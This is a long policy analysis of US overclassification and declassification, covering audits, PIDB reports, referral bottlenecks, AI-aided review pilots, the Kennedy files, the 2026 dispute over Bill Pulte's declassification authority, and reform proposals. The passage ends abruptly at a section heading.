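FAS's *Archive Audit Suggests Overclassification is Rampant* (2006) treated the audit as a snapshot of classification throughout the government. Leonard, then ISOO's director, encouraged a broad reading. In a message attached to the audit, ISOO (2006) warned against assuming the results showed only a problem with old records, because they were "reflective of challenges confronting the classification system as a whole".

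He was probably right about the causes, which included weak quality control and reviewers who asked whether they could keep a record secret but seldom whether they should. The percentages are harder to generalize. Nearly all the records were more than 25 years old, so they had to meet a stricter test for secrecy than new documents do, and the public had already had access to them. Both facts make a needless withdrawal more likely. But the agencies had searched millions of pages for records worth taking back, so the ones they withdrew should have been more sensitive than the average old file.

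### Secrets released by mistake

The same audit is good evidence that agencies sometimes release too much. Most of the withdrawn records in the sample did contain information that met the standard, and much of it had reached the public in the first years of Clinton's order, before agencies had the necessary training and procedures. In 1998 the Air Force and the CIA learned that records revealing sensitive methods of collecting intelligence were on the open shelves. Reviewers from several agencies, including the Air Force, had failed to recognize the sensitive information in them.

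These mistakes were a tiny part of what agencies released. By 2006, agencies had declassified more than a billion pages in just over ten years. The 254 records from the CIA's online case came to 1,243 pages, or about five pages each. If the other withdrawn records were similar, all 25,315 would amount to roughly one page in every 8,000 declassified. The true error rate could be higher, because agencies rechecked only some of the released files. Even a low rate is little reassurance if one of the pages exposes a method that still works. But according to the audit, the officials who wrote Clinton's order never expected zero defects. They accepted some mistaken releases so that agencies would not have to read every page.

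Afterward, the agencies agreed to tell the public whenever they withdrew records for classification reasons, and how many they withdrew. The National Archives' *Report of Records Withdrawn From Public Access* (2025) lists none for the last three months of 2024.

### Inspections of working documents

ISOO's inspectors read documents that agencies are still using, so their results are more relevant to current classification decisions than those of ISCAP and the 2006 auditors, who reviewed mainly historical records. In fiscal year 2024, the inspectors read 161 classified documents at five agencies and found errors or discrepancies in 34 percent.

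The most common fault was citing "multiple sources" for a document's classification without listing them. Other documents gave the wrong source, classifier or duration. Of these faults, only a wrong duration could by itself keep something secret too long, and it could equally make the secrecy too short. So the finding doesn't mean that a third of the documents should have been unclassified. The inspectors do check whether documents are over- or underclassified, but ISOO's report gives no figure for either.

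A missing source list can still prolong secrecy. Suppose the analyst who cited the radar memo in her paper on drones had written only "multiple sources". A reviewer in 2051 could not tell that the radar paragraph came from the Navy's memo and the rest from an intelligence report. The easiest course would be to send the whole paper to every agency that might have an interest in it.

The sample is also a poor guide to the government as a whole. Four of the five agencies mainly used secrets that other agencies had produced, and the inspectors had trouble finding documents to read.

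The classification guides are a more serious concern than the markings. Eight of the nine that ISOO examined that year were deficient, and inspectors can miss needless secrecy when the guide itself is bad. If the radar program's guide makes all test results Secret, an inspector who checks a report against it will find the report correctly marked, even if the report says only that the radar worked normally on a sunny day. The 2006 auditors had the same difficulty at the CIA, whose approved guide they described as very broad.

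### The inspectors general

The Reducing Over-Classification Act of 2010 required the inspectors general of agencies with original classification authority to evaluate their agencies' classification practices twice, by 2013 and by 2016. In 2013, the Justice Department's inspector general found no sign of widespread misclassification but found that some officials persistently misunderstood parts of the process. The Pentagon's inspector general found some overclassification that year but did not believe that officials had used it to conceal lawbreaking or prevent embarrassment.

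These evaluations are the main official evidence against the view that most secrets are needless, and they came from people who could read the documents. Inspectors general have considerable independence, though each works inside the agency under review. The bigger limitation is that they checked whether officials had followed the rules, and an official can follow every rule and still classify something harmless because the classification guide requires it. Their findings are more consistent with officials overclassifying out of caution and habit than to hide misconduct. That agrees with Leonard's view that classifying the Drake email was improper but reflexive.

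### Half, three-quarters or ninety percent

Officials who have worked with secrets often give much higher figures than any of these reviews:

- Rodney McDaniel, who had been executive secretary of the National Security Council under Reagan, was the unnamed official behind the Moynihan Commission's highest estimate, 90 percent. That figure and his remark about bureaucratic turf are therefore one person's opinion.
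- The Seitz Task Force arrived at its own 90 percent separately, but only for scientific and technical information.
- Carol Haave, a deputy under secretary of defense responsible for security, told a House subcommittee in 2004 that about half of classified information was overclassified. Leonard, testifying beside her as ISOO's director, thought it was more than half.
- Thomas Kean, who chaired the commission on the September 11 attacks, said that three-quarters of the classified material he had read should not have been secret.

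These people knew the system well, and Haave and Leonard were admitting a fault in something they helped to run, so their testimony is good evidence that the problem is large. But none of them drew a sample of documents, recorded a judgment on each one and counted the results. They may also have been estimating different things, since a Top Secret paper that should have been Secret is overclassified but still shouldn't be released. Kean was reading about an attack that investigators and journalists had already described at length, so a larger share of his material may have been harmless than in a typical intelligence file.

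Two years after Leonard testified, auditors at his own office, ISOO, found fault with at most 36 percent of their sample, counting every questionable record. That figure doesn't necessarily conflict with his estimate, because the auditors passed any record that contained a single real secret, while Leonard could have been counting documents classified at too high a level. Estimates of overclassification depend heavily on how the term is defined.

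No published study has taken a random sample of documents from across the government and had readers from other agencies judge each one without relying on the guide used to classify it. Such a study would settle the matter if it reported separately how many documents needed no classification, how many were classified too high, and how many were classified too low or lacked a marking they needed. ISOO could make a modest start by publishing what its inspectors already conclude about over- and underclassification in the documents they read.

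## Why old secrets pile up, according to the Public Interest Declassification Board

A record that needed protection in 1990 may need none today, but it usually stays secret until someone reviews it. The PIDB, an advisory board that Congress created in 2000, has studied why those reviews fall so far behind. According to the American Historical Association's *The Public Interest Declassification Board Issues Its First Report*, the Bush administration took more than five years to name the board's members. The board has since sent presidents four major reports, and much of its advice appears in more than one of them.

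### Advice that kept coming back

The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Improving Declassification* (2007) covered 15 problems. The board complained mainly about delay, writing, "What can be put off is put off" (quoted in Free Government Information's *Improving Declassification*). The National Coalition for History (2008) reported that the board wanted better ways to identify historically significant records and review them first. The board also warned that agencies had to prepare for electronic records, according to the Center for Effective Government's *Public Interest Board Attempts to Improve Declassification*.

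Obama put many of these recommendations into his 2009 order, including the National Declassification Center, and asked the Public Interest Declassification Board to design a more fundamental change. Its *Transforming the Security Classification System* (2012) made 14 recommendations. The board wanted two levels of classification instead of three, and a White House committee to force reforms through. It also wanted short-lived secrets to expire without review. For example, agencies could have released some tactical information from the Gulf War at the cease-fire in February 1991. Agencies sent back a number of negative comments. The board's chair, Nancy Soderberg, told Obama that there was "little recognition among Government practitioners that there is a fundamental problem".

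The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Setting Priorities* (2014) dealt with the order in which agencies review records. Automatic declassification goes by age, so routine paperwork gets as much attention as the records of a war. The board wanted agencies to start with the subjects that most interested the public, and it collected 149 suggestions. It repeated much of its earlier advice in *A Vision for the Digital Age* (2020).

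| Recommendation | 2012 | 2014 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review the most important historical records first | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Develop software to help reviewers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stop withholding a whole record over one exempt passage | As a long-term goal | Yes | Yes |
| Replace three levels of classification with two | Yes | No | Yes |
| Put a committee or senior official in charge of reform | Yes | No | Yes |
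| Protect officials who decide in good faith not to classify | Yes | No | No |

Some of this advice may have failed because it was weak. The board believed that two levels might reduce classification, but like the Moynihan Commission, it had no evidence of this. In fiscal year 2011, the State Department marked 61 percent of its original classification decisions Confidential. Under the board's plan, most of that information could have moved into the new lower level.

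The protection for officials, which the board called a "safe harbor", would have addressed the fear of blame most directly. The board did not include it in its 2014 or 2020 recommendations, when it placed more hope in software and central management. Progress was slow even there. In 2009 Obama told the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence to support research for the new center, and in 2020 the board called action on this "long overdue".

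### Compartments without limits

The board traced part of the backlog to the way officials create secrets. From the 1980s, agencies set up many more special compartments and similar restrictions called special access programs, each with its own rules for handling and sharing information. The board found in 2012 that "no operational incentives existed to impose limits" on this growth. A manager who opens a new compartment gains control over who sees the program's work, but other people have to learn its rules, and decades later a reviewer has to find out whether those rules still matter. Someone cleared for one compartment can't see how many others exist, so few people know how large the system has become.

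Agencies can limit the number of compartments when their leaders insist, as the intelligence agencies did before 1997. The PIDB gave no count to show whether the number had risen since. But it did find that some agencies held information so tightly that their own records officers could not see it, and so could not judge whether it was worth keeping for historians. Reducing the number of compartments would not solve that problem.

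### Six steps to the open shelves

Suppose the memo about the radar that fails in heavy rain also quotes a CIA estimate of a foreign drone and some Air Force test results. It comes due for automatic declassification at the end of 2051. If agencies still follow the procedure that the PIDB charted in 2014, this is what happens:

1. A Navy reviewer reads the memo line by line, and a second person often reads it too. They decide only about the Navy's information. If they find one exempt word, the whole memo stays secret and joins a queue for review at 50 years, in 2076.
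2. If the memo passes, the reviewer lists the CIA and the Air Force on a standard form as agencies that also need to see it.
3. The Navy checks the quality of its review, certifies that it has looked for nuclear secrets, and transfers the memo to classified storage at the National Archives.
4. Energy Department specialists search a sample of the records for nuclear information that the Navy missed. If they find any, the Navy has to go through the records again, page by page.
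5. The National Declassification Center sends the memo to the CIA and then to the Air Force. Each can clear its own information, withhold it, or name another agency that ought to review the memo.
6. Archives staff check for private personal information and other legal restrictions before they put the memo on the open shelves.

None of these people has to ask how useful the memo would be to a historian.

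Clinton's 1995 order was meant to spare agencies from reviewing most old records by hand. Agencies with real secrets to protect instead built programs to review everything before the 25-year deadline. The board credited the deadline with driving mass declassification, but found that agencies had declassified hardly any records without someone looking at them first.

Pass-fail reviews like the Navy's also create more work later. Between fiscal years 2009 and 2013, agencies withheld about 115 million pages through such reviews, mostly records from the mid-1980s that will come due for review again in the mid-2030s. Over the same period, the share of pages they declassified fell from 55 percent to 49 percent. While this new backlog grew, the agencies were also processing a separate one of 357 million older pages, for which the board congratulated them in 2014.

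The board argued that blacking out only the exempt words would release far more. In fiscal year 2013, agencies did this when they answered requests for mandatory declassification review, and they released all or part of 97 percent of the pages. As with ISCAP's reversals, the comparison makes the method look better than it is, because people choose what to request and a partly released page may be mostly black. Agencies also blacked out exempt words in a smaller program of voluntary reviews, where they released only 16 percent of the pages. The board reported a cost of about $1.65 a page for both methods, but apparently only because it divided the total cost in proportion to the number of pages, so its figures can't show whether careful blacking out costs more in the short run.

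### Four agencies, four vetoes

Referral gives each agency a veto over its own information, and the vetoes add up. If each of four agencies independently clears a record with probability 0.8, the chance that all four clear it is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41

So 59 percent of records stay at least partly secret, although no agency objects to more than 20 percent of them. For 80 percent of records to be cleared by all four agencies, each agency would have to clear almost 95 percent.

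Similar arithmetic explains why agencies value referral. If each of four reviewers has a 20 percent chance of overlooking a dangerous fact, all four will overlook it only 0.16 percent of the time. This assumes that each reviewer could recognize the danger, but agencies refer records to each other because a Navy reviewer may not know which details of a CIA report are sensitive.

Real reviews are not independent, because the agencies all read the same record and tend to worry about the same things, such as an informant's name. If all four agencies objected to the same 20 percent of records, the other 80 percent would be released. At the opposite extreme, each agency might object to a different 20 percent, since each has its own secrets, and only 20 percent would be released. Reviewers may also influence each other. A reviewer who sees that another agency has objected gains little by arguing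 for release. A record that four agencies need to review is probably also more sensitive than one that needs no referral. The figure of 41 percent therefore illustrates how ordinary caution can build up, and is not an estimate of how many records agencies release.

Referral also takes time. In 2012 the PIDB found that agencies reviewed records one after another with little pressure to hurry. The rules allowed them up to three extra years, which the board wanted to abolish. Agencies also rarely shared their declassification guides with each other, because they feared losing control of their information. A reviewer who can't look up what the CIA still protects has good reason to refer the record to the CIA. The board proposed that agencies that would not share their guides should give up their right to review.

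### Why agencies are careful

In 2014 the PIDB called reviewers' shortcuts understandable, since agencies had too little money for declassification and their first priority was to avoid releasing sensitive information by mistake. Most agencies also saw the work as a service to historians with little bearing on their own mission, so a manager who had to choose between hiring reviewers and analysts would usually hire analysts.

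Congress has added to the caution. Its defense acts for fiscal years 1999 and 2000 set special requirements for keeping nuclear information out of released records, and the board found that agencies were especially unwilling to take risks in carrying them out. Caution is easy to justify for bomb designs, but the military's old records of where it stored nuclear weapons, and how many, had similar protection and no regular review. In 2012, fifty years after the Cuban missile crisis, the government still had not declassified key information about the settlement, although much of it was available from other sources.

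Combest raised another worry, that records which are harmless on their own may reveal a secret together. One file might list the days when a ship cut short its exercises, and another might record the weather. Neither mentions the radar, but someone who compares them may notice that the ship always stopped when it rained. Computers make such comparisons easier. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar year 2024* (2025) reports that a conference panelist had heard that people were using AI to fill in the gaps in redacted documents. That was hearsay, and the AI's guesses may be wrong, but a hostile intelligence service could check them against other sources.

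This is a serious reason to be careful with large releases. It is a weaker defense of page-by-page review, because a reviewer who clears the ship's log will probably never see the weather report. The board expected reviews organized by topic to require more knowledge of the subject. Such reviews would also give related records to the same person, who would be more likely to notice what they reveal together.

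### Few reviewers and many files

In fiscal year 2024, agencies reported the equivalent of 1,384 full-time employees working on declassification, according to ISOO. Of these, 539 handled freedom-of-information requests and 390 worked on automatic declassification. Smaller groups included 97 on mandatory declassification review, 72 on court cases and 58 checking manuscripts before publication.

The largest group answers requests from outsiders. Someone who requests a record can sue if the agency doesn't respond, which gives the agency a reason to respond promptly. Nobody is waiting for most of the boxes of records that come due for review because of their age. The PIDB found in 2014 that the pass-fail method used in these age-based reviews was also adding to the queues of requests. When a reviewer withholds a whole record over one word, a historian who wants the rest has to request it.

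Electronic records make the shortage of reviewers much worse. In 2012 one intelligence agency was adding about a petabyte of classified data every 18 months. The PIDB compared a petabyte to 20 million four-drawer filing cabinets full of text and estimated that one person could review ten cabinets a year. At that rate, the 390 people who worked on automatic declassification in 2024 would need more than 5,000 years to review one petabyte.

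The actual workload is smaller than the board estimated, since agencies only have to review records of permanent historical value, and much of the data may be images or duplicates. The board's conversions are also unreliable. It equated a petabyte with 1.2 trillion pages, but its own figure of 112 million pages per terabyte gives about 112 billion. But even if the workload were a thousandth of the board's estimate, those 390 people would need about five years to review what one agency produced in a year and a half.

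The larger electronic collections are only now reaching the 25-year deadline. The first records of George W. Bush's presidency, from 2001, reach it on December 31, 2026. His presidential library holds about 80 terabytes of digital material, classified and unclassified, compared with about 4 in Bill Clinton's and 250 in Barack Obama's. In 2020 the PIDB wrote that the National Archives could not manage any volume of classified electronic records. Some intelligence agencies' freedom-of-information offices had no access to the government's Top Secret network, so staff had to carry documents to other agencies by hand.

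### Software and the tolerated error

The State Department has started using AI to help review diplomatic cables, the messages between embassies and Washington. Its officials told the PIDB there were too many for people to review unaided. The department began a pilot in 2022 and made its first public release in late 2023. By June 2024, it had reviewed 450,000 cables with the new process. It then started a second pilot for freedom-of-information requests, which was still in testing.

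The board called the first pilot a success, but its account doesn't say how many cables were released or how often the software agreed with human reviewers. The 450,000 figure therefore measures only speed. Even a high rate of agreement would not show that the software made good decisions. If the department trained the software on its reviewers' past decisions, the software would copy their excessive caution along with their good judgment.

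Evidence from other projects is also thin. Scientists at the University of Texas built the CIA and the National Archives a tool for finding sensitive passages and tried it on 87,000 emails from the Reagan administration. In 2015 its developers told the board that it was substantially accurate. In 2020 the board went further and wrote that new technologies had "conclusively" proved more accurate than human review. Its example was the project that merged the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's classification guides, but merging guides doesn't test whether software can review documents.

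Software reduces the effort of review. In the earlier example of an official deciding whether to release one record, the effort cost $15 and the expected blame cost $20. A program that did all the reading would remove the $15, but the official would still lose $20 by releasing the record.

Someone also has to decide how many mistakes to allow. Suppose one setting of the software would release 300,000 of the 450,000 cables, including 30 with real secrets in them, and a stricter setting would release 150,000, including 3. A manager who chooses the looser setting may have to explain the 27 additional mistakes to a congressional committee, and will probably get little credit for the 150,000 additional cables. The manager therefore has the same reason to be strict as a reviewer with a single file, but the manager's choice affects every cable.

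Software could change the incentive if leaders used it differently. If the Secretary of State approved an error rate in advance, mistakes within that rate would be an expected result of the policy, and the manager would have less to fear. The department could also test the software on cables that experts had already judged, counting both the harmless cables it withheld and the secrets it released. Agencies seldom measure human reviewers that way. At the 2024 conference, panelists agreed that the government and the public would have to accept some errors. They also worried that an adversary could hack a declassification system, which would be a more serious failure than one reviewer's mistake.

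### Waiting for the 9/11 Commission's records

The commission that investigated the September 11 attacks published its report in 2004 and wanted its records released as fully as possible. Since 2021, the PIDB has been pressing for the release of two groups of those records. One is a summary of the President's Daily Briefings, the intelligence reports prepared for the president. The other is the commission's notes from interviews with senior officials in the Clinton and Bush administrations.

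brogers (2026), in *Declassifying High-Priority 9/11 Records*, a post on the board's blog, explained that the board asked for the summary because reviewing every briefing would involve a large volume of highly sensitive records at several agencies. In other words, it narrowed its request partly to avoid the delays of referral. The government released the record of the commission's interview with Bush and Vice President Dick Cheney on November 9, 2022. The released file carries the ISCAP case number 2012-163, so the case had apparently been open for ten years.

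The notes of five other interviews were still awaiting declassification on September 1, 2026. The commission had interviewed former national security advisors Condoleezza Rice and Samuel Berger, White House counterterrorism adviser Richard Clarke, CIA director George Tenet, and CIA officer Michael Scheuer. The board wrote to Trump about the records on June 30, and ISCAP is now reviewing them.

The agencies have not missed the automatic declassification deadline, which may not apply to some of these records until the end of 2029. Notes of interviews with a CIA director may also contain real secrets about how the agency collects intelligence, which would justify blacking out parts of them. But that doesn't explain why the government still hasn't decided which parts to black out five years after the board asked.

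## Attempts to change the incentives, from 1992 to 2026

At a public meeting of the Public Interest Declassification Board (PIDB) in January 2026, vice chair Ezra Cohen warned that the 9/11 records were on track to come out as late as the files on President Kennedy's assassination, or later. ClearanceJobs reported that Senator Elissa Slotkin, a former CIA analyst, said of her training at the same meeting, "You never want to be the gal who underclassifies."

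Reformers have been trying to change the incentives behind that advice since at least 1992. In the earlier inequalities, they can raise the reward for releasing a record (*r*) or the penalty for withholding it (*k*), or reduce the effort (*e*) or the expected blame (*bB*). They can also give the decision to someone else.

### Five outsiders and the Kennedy files

By 1992, many Americans believed the government was hiding something about the Kennedy assassination, and the film *JFK* had added to the suspicion. Congress passed a law that year letting a new Assassination Records Review Board, rather than the agencies that held the files, decide whether to release them. Its five members were private citizens who had never investigated or researched the killing. The President appointed them but could dismiss them only for cause.

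Under the law, agencies had to release a record unless they had clear and convincing evidence that release would do harm. The board required agencies to explain the specific harm, and did not accept "national security" or "individual privacy" as sufficient reasons. Agencies complained that this used up scarce money. An agency that lost could appeal only to the President, who had to decide personally, so its leaders had to consider whether a detail such as a name in an old cable was important enough to bring to the President.

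These rules made records harder to withhold, especially harmless ones. In the earlier example, an official who released a harmless record expected to lose $35 in effort and blame. If justifying withholding takes $50 worth of work, the official loses less by releasing the record. A flat $50 charge for withholding would have the same effect on this record, but it would also push officials to release dangerous ones. A burden of proof is more selective, because a reviewer can quickly explain why a living informant's name needs protection but may never find evidence that a harmless memo does. The board probably also reduced reviewers' fear of blame, since a reviewer it overruled could say that the decision was not theirs.

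The board worked slowly at first, but its decisions became precedents that its staff and the agencies' reviewers applied to similar information. It also sometimes avoided referrals by having all the agencies with an interest in a group of documents clear them together.

The board had voted on more than 27,000 previously redacted records by the time it closed in September 1998. Agencies agreed to release about 33,000 more without a vote. The collection at the National Archives then held more than four million pages.

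Agencies still withheld some material. The law set a final deadline of October 2017 but let the President postpone releases that would do serious harm. Trump, in his first term, and then Joe Biden postponed releases at the agencies' request. By 2023 more than 99 percent of the records were public, but a few thousand still had redactions.

The board also couldn't be sure it had seen everything. It had an official at each agency swear, under penalty of perjury, that staff had searched diligently, but it worried that uncooperative agencies had tried to outlast it. In February 2025 the FBI said it had found about 2,400 records that it had not previously linked to the assassination. It credited a newer system for storing and indexing its files, so the records may have been missed because of poor filing rather than concealment.

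Critics thought the project was too expensive and interfered with the broader declassification under Clinton's order. The board defended the cost, but acknowledged that earlier investigations had already gathered most of the Kennedy records in one place. It also expected that few other events would justify a similar effort. The board's work is good evidence that outsiders with legal powers can make agencies release old secrets. That evidence is less relevant to new documents, because no board could hear arguments about tens of millions of markings a year.

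### Awards for accurate marking

The Reducing Over-Classification Act of 2010 was meant to influence the people who mark new documents. It allowed agency heads to consider an employee's "consistent and proper classification of information" when giving cash awards. Rewarding accuracy avoided the danger of paying people to release whatever they could.

But the Act allowed, and did not require, agencies to consider accurate marking when giving awards, and they had to pay for the awards from their existing budgets. They would also have needed to know who deserved an award, and Goitein (2023) noted in *Modernizing the Government's Classification System* that agencies could not identify even the employees who overclassified.

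The Act also required more training, which could help officials who overclassified out of ignorance. But the Act did not protect officials who left a document unmarked if someone later decided it was sensitive. Its clearest result was two rounds of evaluations by inspectors general, who mostly found misunderstanding of the rules rather than concealment.

### Cancelling old guides

Obama's order requires agencies to review their classification guides periodically and remove information that no longer needs protection. Agencies cancelled or merged hundreds of guides in the first review, which ended in 2012. In the second, which ended in June 2017, they cancelled 221 and merged 533. According to Goitein, agencies still had more than 2,000 guides in fiscal year 2017, and many were hundreds of pages long.

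Changing a guide can affect many documents. If the radar program's guide stops listing the radar's weakness in rain, analysts who mention it no longer have to mark their papers for that reason. They also have less to fear from leaving the finding unmarked, because they can cite the guide if anyone objects.

However, the official who removes the line takes on the risk for all of them. If an enemy exploits the weakness, investigators will ask who changed the guide. Officials can satisfy a review more safely by merging guides or cancelling those for equipment that nobody uses anymore.

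The reviews may have contributed to the fall in derivative decisions after 2012, but they did not fix the guides. ISOO, which has scored guides line by line since 2019, still found nearly all of its 2024 sample deficient.

### Committees, bills and a management agenda

In 2013, Obama's administration announced the White House committee on classification that the PIDB had requested. FAS thought the committee's White House leadership might help it overcome the agencies' separate habits. But FAS also warned that the administration had no explicit theory of how overclassification occurs and had not even settled on a definition of it. In 2020, the PIDB again asked for a committee or senior official to lead reform.

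On June 2, 2022, Biden's National Security Council staff sent agencies a memo aimed at overhauling how the executive branch handled classified information, special access programs and controlled unclassified information. ISOO was still taking part in the discussions in 2024. It reported that participants had identified some important improvements, but that the discussions had not led to any new policies.

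The discussions did slow an existing reform, Obama's order on controlled unclassified information. Many agencies paused or slowed their work on it because officials were considering whether to revise or replace it. ISOO had told agencies to issue their policies by the end of 2020, a deadline that the pandemic had already made hard to meet. By the end of fiscal year 2024, only half of the agencies had finished. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence expected to need until the end of 2029.

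Congress made some smaller changes in provisions enacted with the intelligence authorization for fiscal year 2024, which covered areas such as training, technology and the review of old records. These could make officials better informed and their work easier, but those who overclassified still faced little risk of being penalized.

The bipartisan Classification Reform for Transparency Act of 2024 was more ambitious, but Congress did not pass it. Among other things, it proposed a task force to tighten the criteria for classification. Clearer criteria would make it easier to show that a marking was wrong, which agencies must be able to do before they can fairly punish or reward officials for their marking decisions.

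The second Trump administration gave overclassification more prominence in December 2025, when the *President's Management Agenda* (Vought and Deland, 2025) listed "End Censorship and Over-Classification" among the government's priorities. Its three goals under that heading were to end government censorship, to reverse "malicious schemes to hide truth," and to abolish intelligence activity that improperly targets Americans. None of them covered classification guides, penalties or the backlog, and the agenda set no deadlines or targets. ClearanceJobs described it as pushing agencies to justify secrecy and speed up declassification, but the one-page framework does not explain how.

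By the following spring, reform was still at the planning stage. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) listed "charting a path" to wider declassification reform among its priorities. In 2025, the board had watched software demonstrations, including of the CIA's tools for speeding up its reviews. It had also persuaded members of both houses of Congress to ask for its advice on releasing particular records.

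The Pentagon went further with its trial of AI-aided classification tools, which the Air Force developed under the name ACME. In August 2026, the Air Force told potential suppliers that hundreds of officials with original classification authority were relying on outdated programs, which contributed to frequent overclassification. ExecutiveGov reports that the Air Force also had a backlog of about 140 million paper pages. The deputy secretary's October memo required a limited version of the tools within 180 days, or by early April 2027. On November 24, Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026) reported that the rollout was under way.

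Like the State Department's software for reviewing cables, ACME will probably reduce effort without removing the fear of blame. It could also make audits easier if it records who decided what and why. The Pentagon could promise to protect officials who followed the software's advice in good faith, but that might tempt them to stop looking for dangers the software missed.

### Release on the president's orders

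A president can bypass most of these problems by ordering a release. On January 23, 2025, Trump ordered the government to plan the full release of its remaining records on the assassinations of John F. Kennedy, Robert F. Kennedy and Martin Luther King Jr. On March 17 he announced that the John F. Kennedy files would come out the next day, and the National Archives then posted tens of thousands of pages. In July the administration released more than 230,000 pages about King's assassination.

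These orders changed who decided and who would take the blame. Reviewers who released Kennedy records were doing what the president wanted, and they had to explain any they withheld. Agencies had persuaded two presidents to protect some of those records for more than seven years after the 2017 deadline, but most of these became public less than two months after Trump's order.

The hurry also did harm. The Kennedy files exposed the Social Security numbers of former congressional staff members, many of them still alive, and the government had to help them guard against identity theft. Social Security numbers are not military secrets, but the mistake shows why some fear of blame is useful, because it gives reviewers a reason to read a page before releasing it.

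The King files raised another privacy problem, because the FBI had spied on King's personal life to discredit him. Before the release, two of his children asked the public to read the files with empathy and restraint.

### The dispute over Bill Pulte

In June 2026, Trump made Bill Pulte acting Director of National Intelligence. Pulte ran the Federal Housing Finance Agency and had no national security experience. On July 1, Trump said he had told Pulte, "You can declassify whatever you want," according to Reuters' *Trump urges acting spy chief to declassify records, including on 2020 election* (2026).

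CNN's *Trump afirma que le ordenó al nuevo director interino de Inteligencia Nacional* (2026) reported that Trump hoped Pulte would release material about the 2020 election, which Trump falsely claims was stolen through widespread fraud. NBC News had reported that a White House task force was gathering intelligence documents on the subject. When reporters asked whether Pulte could release election records, Trump said yes but told them to ask Pulte.

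A White House official told Reuters that Trump was "totally committed to sharing as much information with the public as possible." A good argument for letting leaders overrule the agencies is that the agencies' own reviewers have few reasons to release anything. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, who leads a House task force on declassification, had argued in January that releasing records about major historical events would help restore trust in the government. She was speaking about declassification in general, not about Pulte.

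House Democrats warned Pulte not to release election records selectively, the Washington Post reported on July 2. They feared that the White House wanted to use the records to support debunked conspiracy theories. Their concern differs from the former official's warning that Pulte might expose cyber exploits or get people killed, because a selective release could mislead the public without endangering anyone. For example, an official could publish an early report of suspicious activity at a polling place without disclosing that a later report found an innocent explanation.

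Presidents also have their own reasons for secrecy. In 2019, an aide was alarmed that Trump appeared to make aid to Ukraine conditional on an investigation of Joe Biden. Goitein told the Senate that a White House lawyer responded by having the transcript of Trump's call with Ukraine's president moved to a highly classified server that few people could access.

But selective release isn't always dishonest or harmful. To warn the world before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the Biden administration published some of its intelligence about Russia's plans while keeping its sources secret. It chose what to release partly for political effect, but the warning was accurate.

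A presidential order to release records can reduce reviewers' caution about those records, because the president takes the blame for the release. It does little for other records, because nobody is demanding their release and reviewers still bear the risks of releasing them. Officials who expect their reports to be used in political attacks might even write less down or restrict access more tightly.

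An order's terms determine how much room it leaves for political selection. Trump chose the Kennedy files for his own reasons, but he ordered the release of all the remaining records, so he could not easily keep back the ones he disliked. The permission he described giving Pulte had no such limit, so Pulte could release one document and withhold the next without applying any test. The Review Board could also overrule agencies, but Congress had chosen the subject and written the standard.

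Pulte's appointment was meant to be short. By early October, Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar* (2026) was calling Jay Clayton, Trump's nominee for the permanent post, the director. The July reports show what Trump allowed Pulte to release, but not what Pulte released.

### Secrecy under another label

If classifying information became harder, officials might restrict it in other ways. In late June 2026, the Pentagon asked Congress for the power to withhold certain controlled unclassified information requested under the Freedom of Information Act. CBS News' *Pentagon proposes new secrecy power to withhold unclassified records from public-access laws* explains that the "controlled unclassified" label does not currently justify withholding a record. To refuse a request, an agency must show that the record falls under one of the Act's nine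 exemptions.

Under the proposal, the defense secretary could withhold such information after deciding that it concerned vulnerabilities in the national defense and that the harm from disclosure outweighed the public interest. The Pentagon could also stop state and local governments from releasing it under their own laws. A spokesman said the change would provide "more uniform protection and more consistent withholding decisions."

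The Pentagon may need a middle category because it often has to share sensitive details with people who have no clearance. If a shipyard has to repair the radar, for example, the Navy may prefer to give the shipyard an unclassified manual with limits on who can read it, because marking the manual Secret would keep it from many of the workers who need it. The proposal also requires officials to consider the public interest, which Obama's order does not require when they first classify something.

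But the defense secretary would weigh the public's interest against the Pentagon's own. CBS News reports that existing laws protect much of the information the proposal covers, including export-controlled technology and some nuclear records, and that the proposal does not explain why those laws are inadequate. Greg Williams of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said that when he was a contractor, the usual guidance was "when in doubt, mark it as CUI" (controlled unclassified information). He also asked why the Pentagon would not simply classify information that could endanger national security.

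One possible answer is that the label is easier to use, because an official does not need original classification authority to apply it and ISCAP does not hear appeals about it. If the radar program's staff could keep the finding from the public by marking it as controlled, a reform that discouraged Secret markings might have little effect on what the public could read. Lin's prices would also tempt officials to use the label, since unclassified words would be free. Marking the finding as controlled instead of Secret could still help other engineers, who could then read it without a clearance.

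The proposal shows that anyone measuring a future reform should count controlled information as well as classified information. It doesn't prove that secrecy has already moved from the classified label to the controlled one, because the Pentagon had sought similar exemptions before, including one for military tactics in 2017, and classification had not become much harder by 2026. It was also unclear whether Congress would act, because both houses had already drafted their versions of that year's defense bill.

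### Proposals for the next reform

In her September 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Harper proposed changing several of the incentives by law. Agency leaders would pay financial penalties if their agencies habitually overclassified, which would give them a personal reason to fix bad guides and train their staff. The Review Board had similarly argued in its final report that penalties for secrecy "must rival in consequence" those for unauthorized release.

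The government would first need a way to identify habitual overclassification. Harper wants annual public audits with standard counts, but an agency that runs many secret operations will have high counts even if every marking is correct. The auditors would have to judge whether the markings are correct. They would also have to count real secrets that officials had failed to mark, or leaders could avoid the penalty by pressing staff to classify too little.

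Harper also proposed cash awards for employees who successfully challenge a marking in good faith, as Goitein and Shapiro had before her. Paying only for successful challenges would discourage frivolous ones, but the awards would work better if someone other than the original classifier decided the challenges.

### A ten percent levy

Harper's third proposal would require each agency to calculate what classification costs it every year and spend ten percent of that amount on declassification. That would have been about $1.84 billion in fiscal year 2017, when agencies spent $102.58 million on declassification. At the PIDB's rough estimate of $1.65 a page, $1.84 billion would pay to review more than a billion pages a year. Agencies would probably need years to find and clear enough reviewers.

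The levy would do more to reduce the backlog than to prevent new secrets. Harper calls it a tax, but each agency would spend the money on its own declassification program, and marking one more memo Secret would barely change the amount. Lin's pricing scheme would give officials a financial reason to leave the memo unmarked, but the levy would not.

Agencies could also reduce the levy by reporting lower costs, so the levy would need a more reliable accounting system than the one that produced ISOO's old totals. With more money, reviewers might read more pages but still withhold them for the same reasons.

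### Release powers for the Archives

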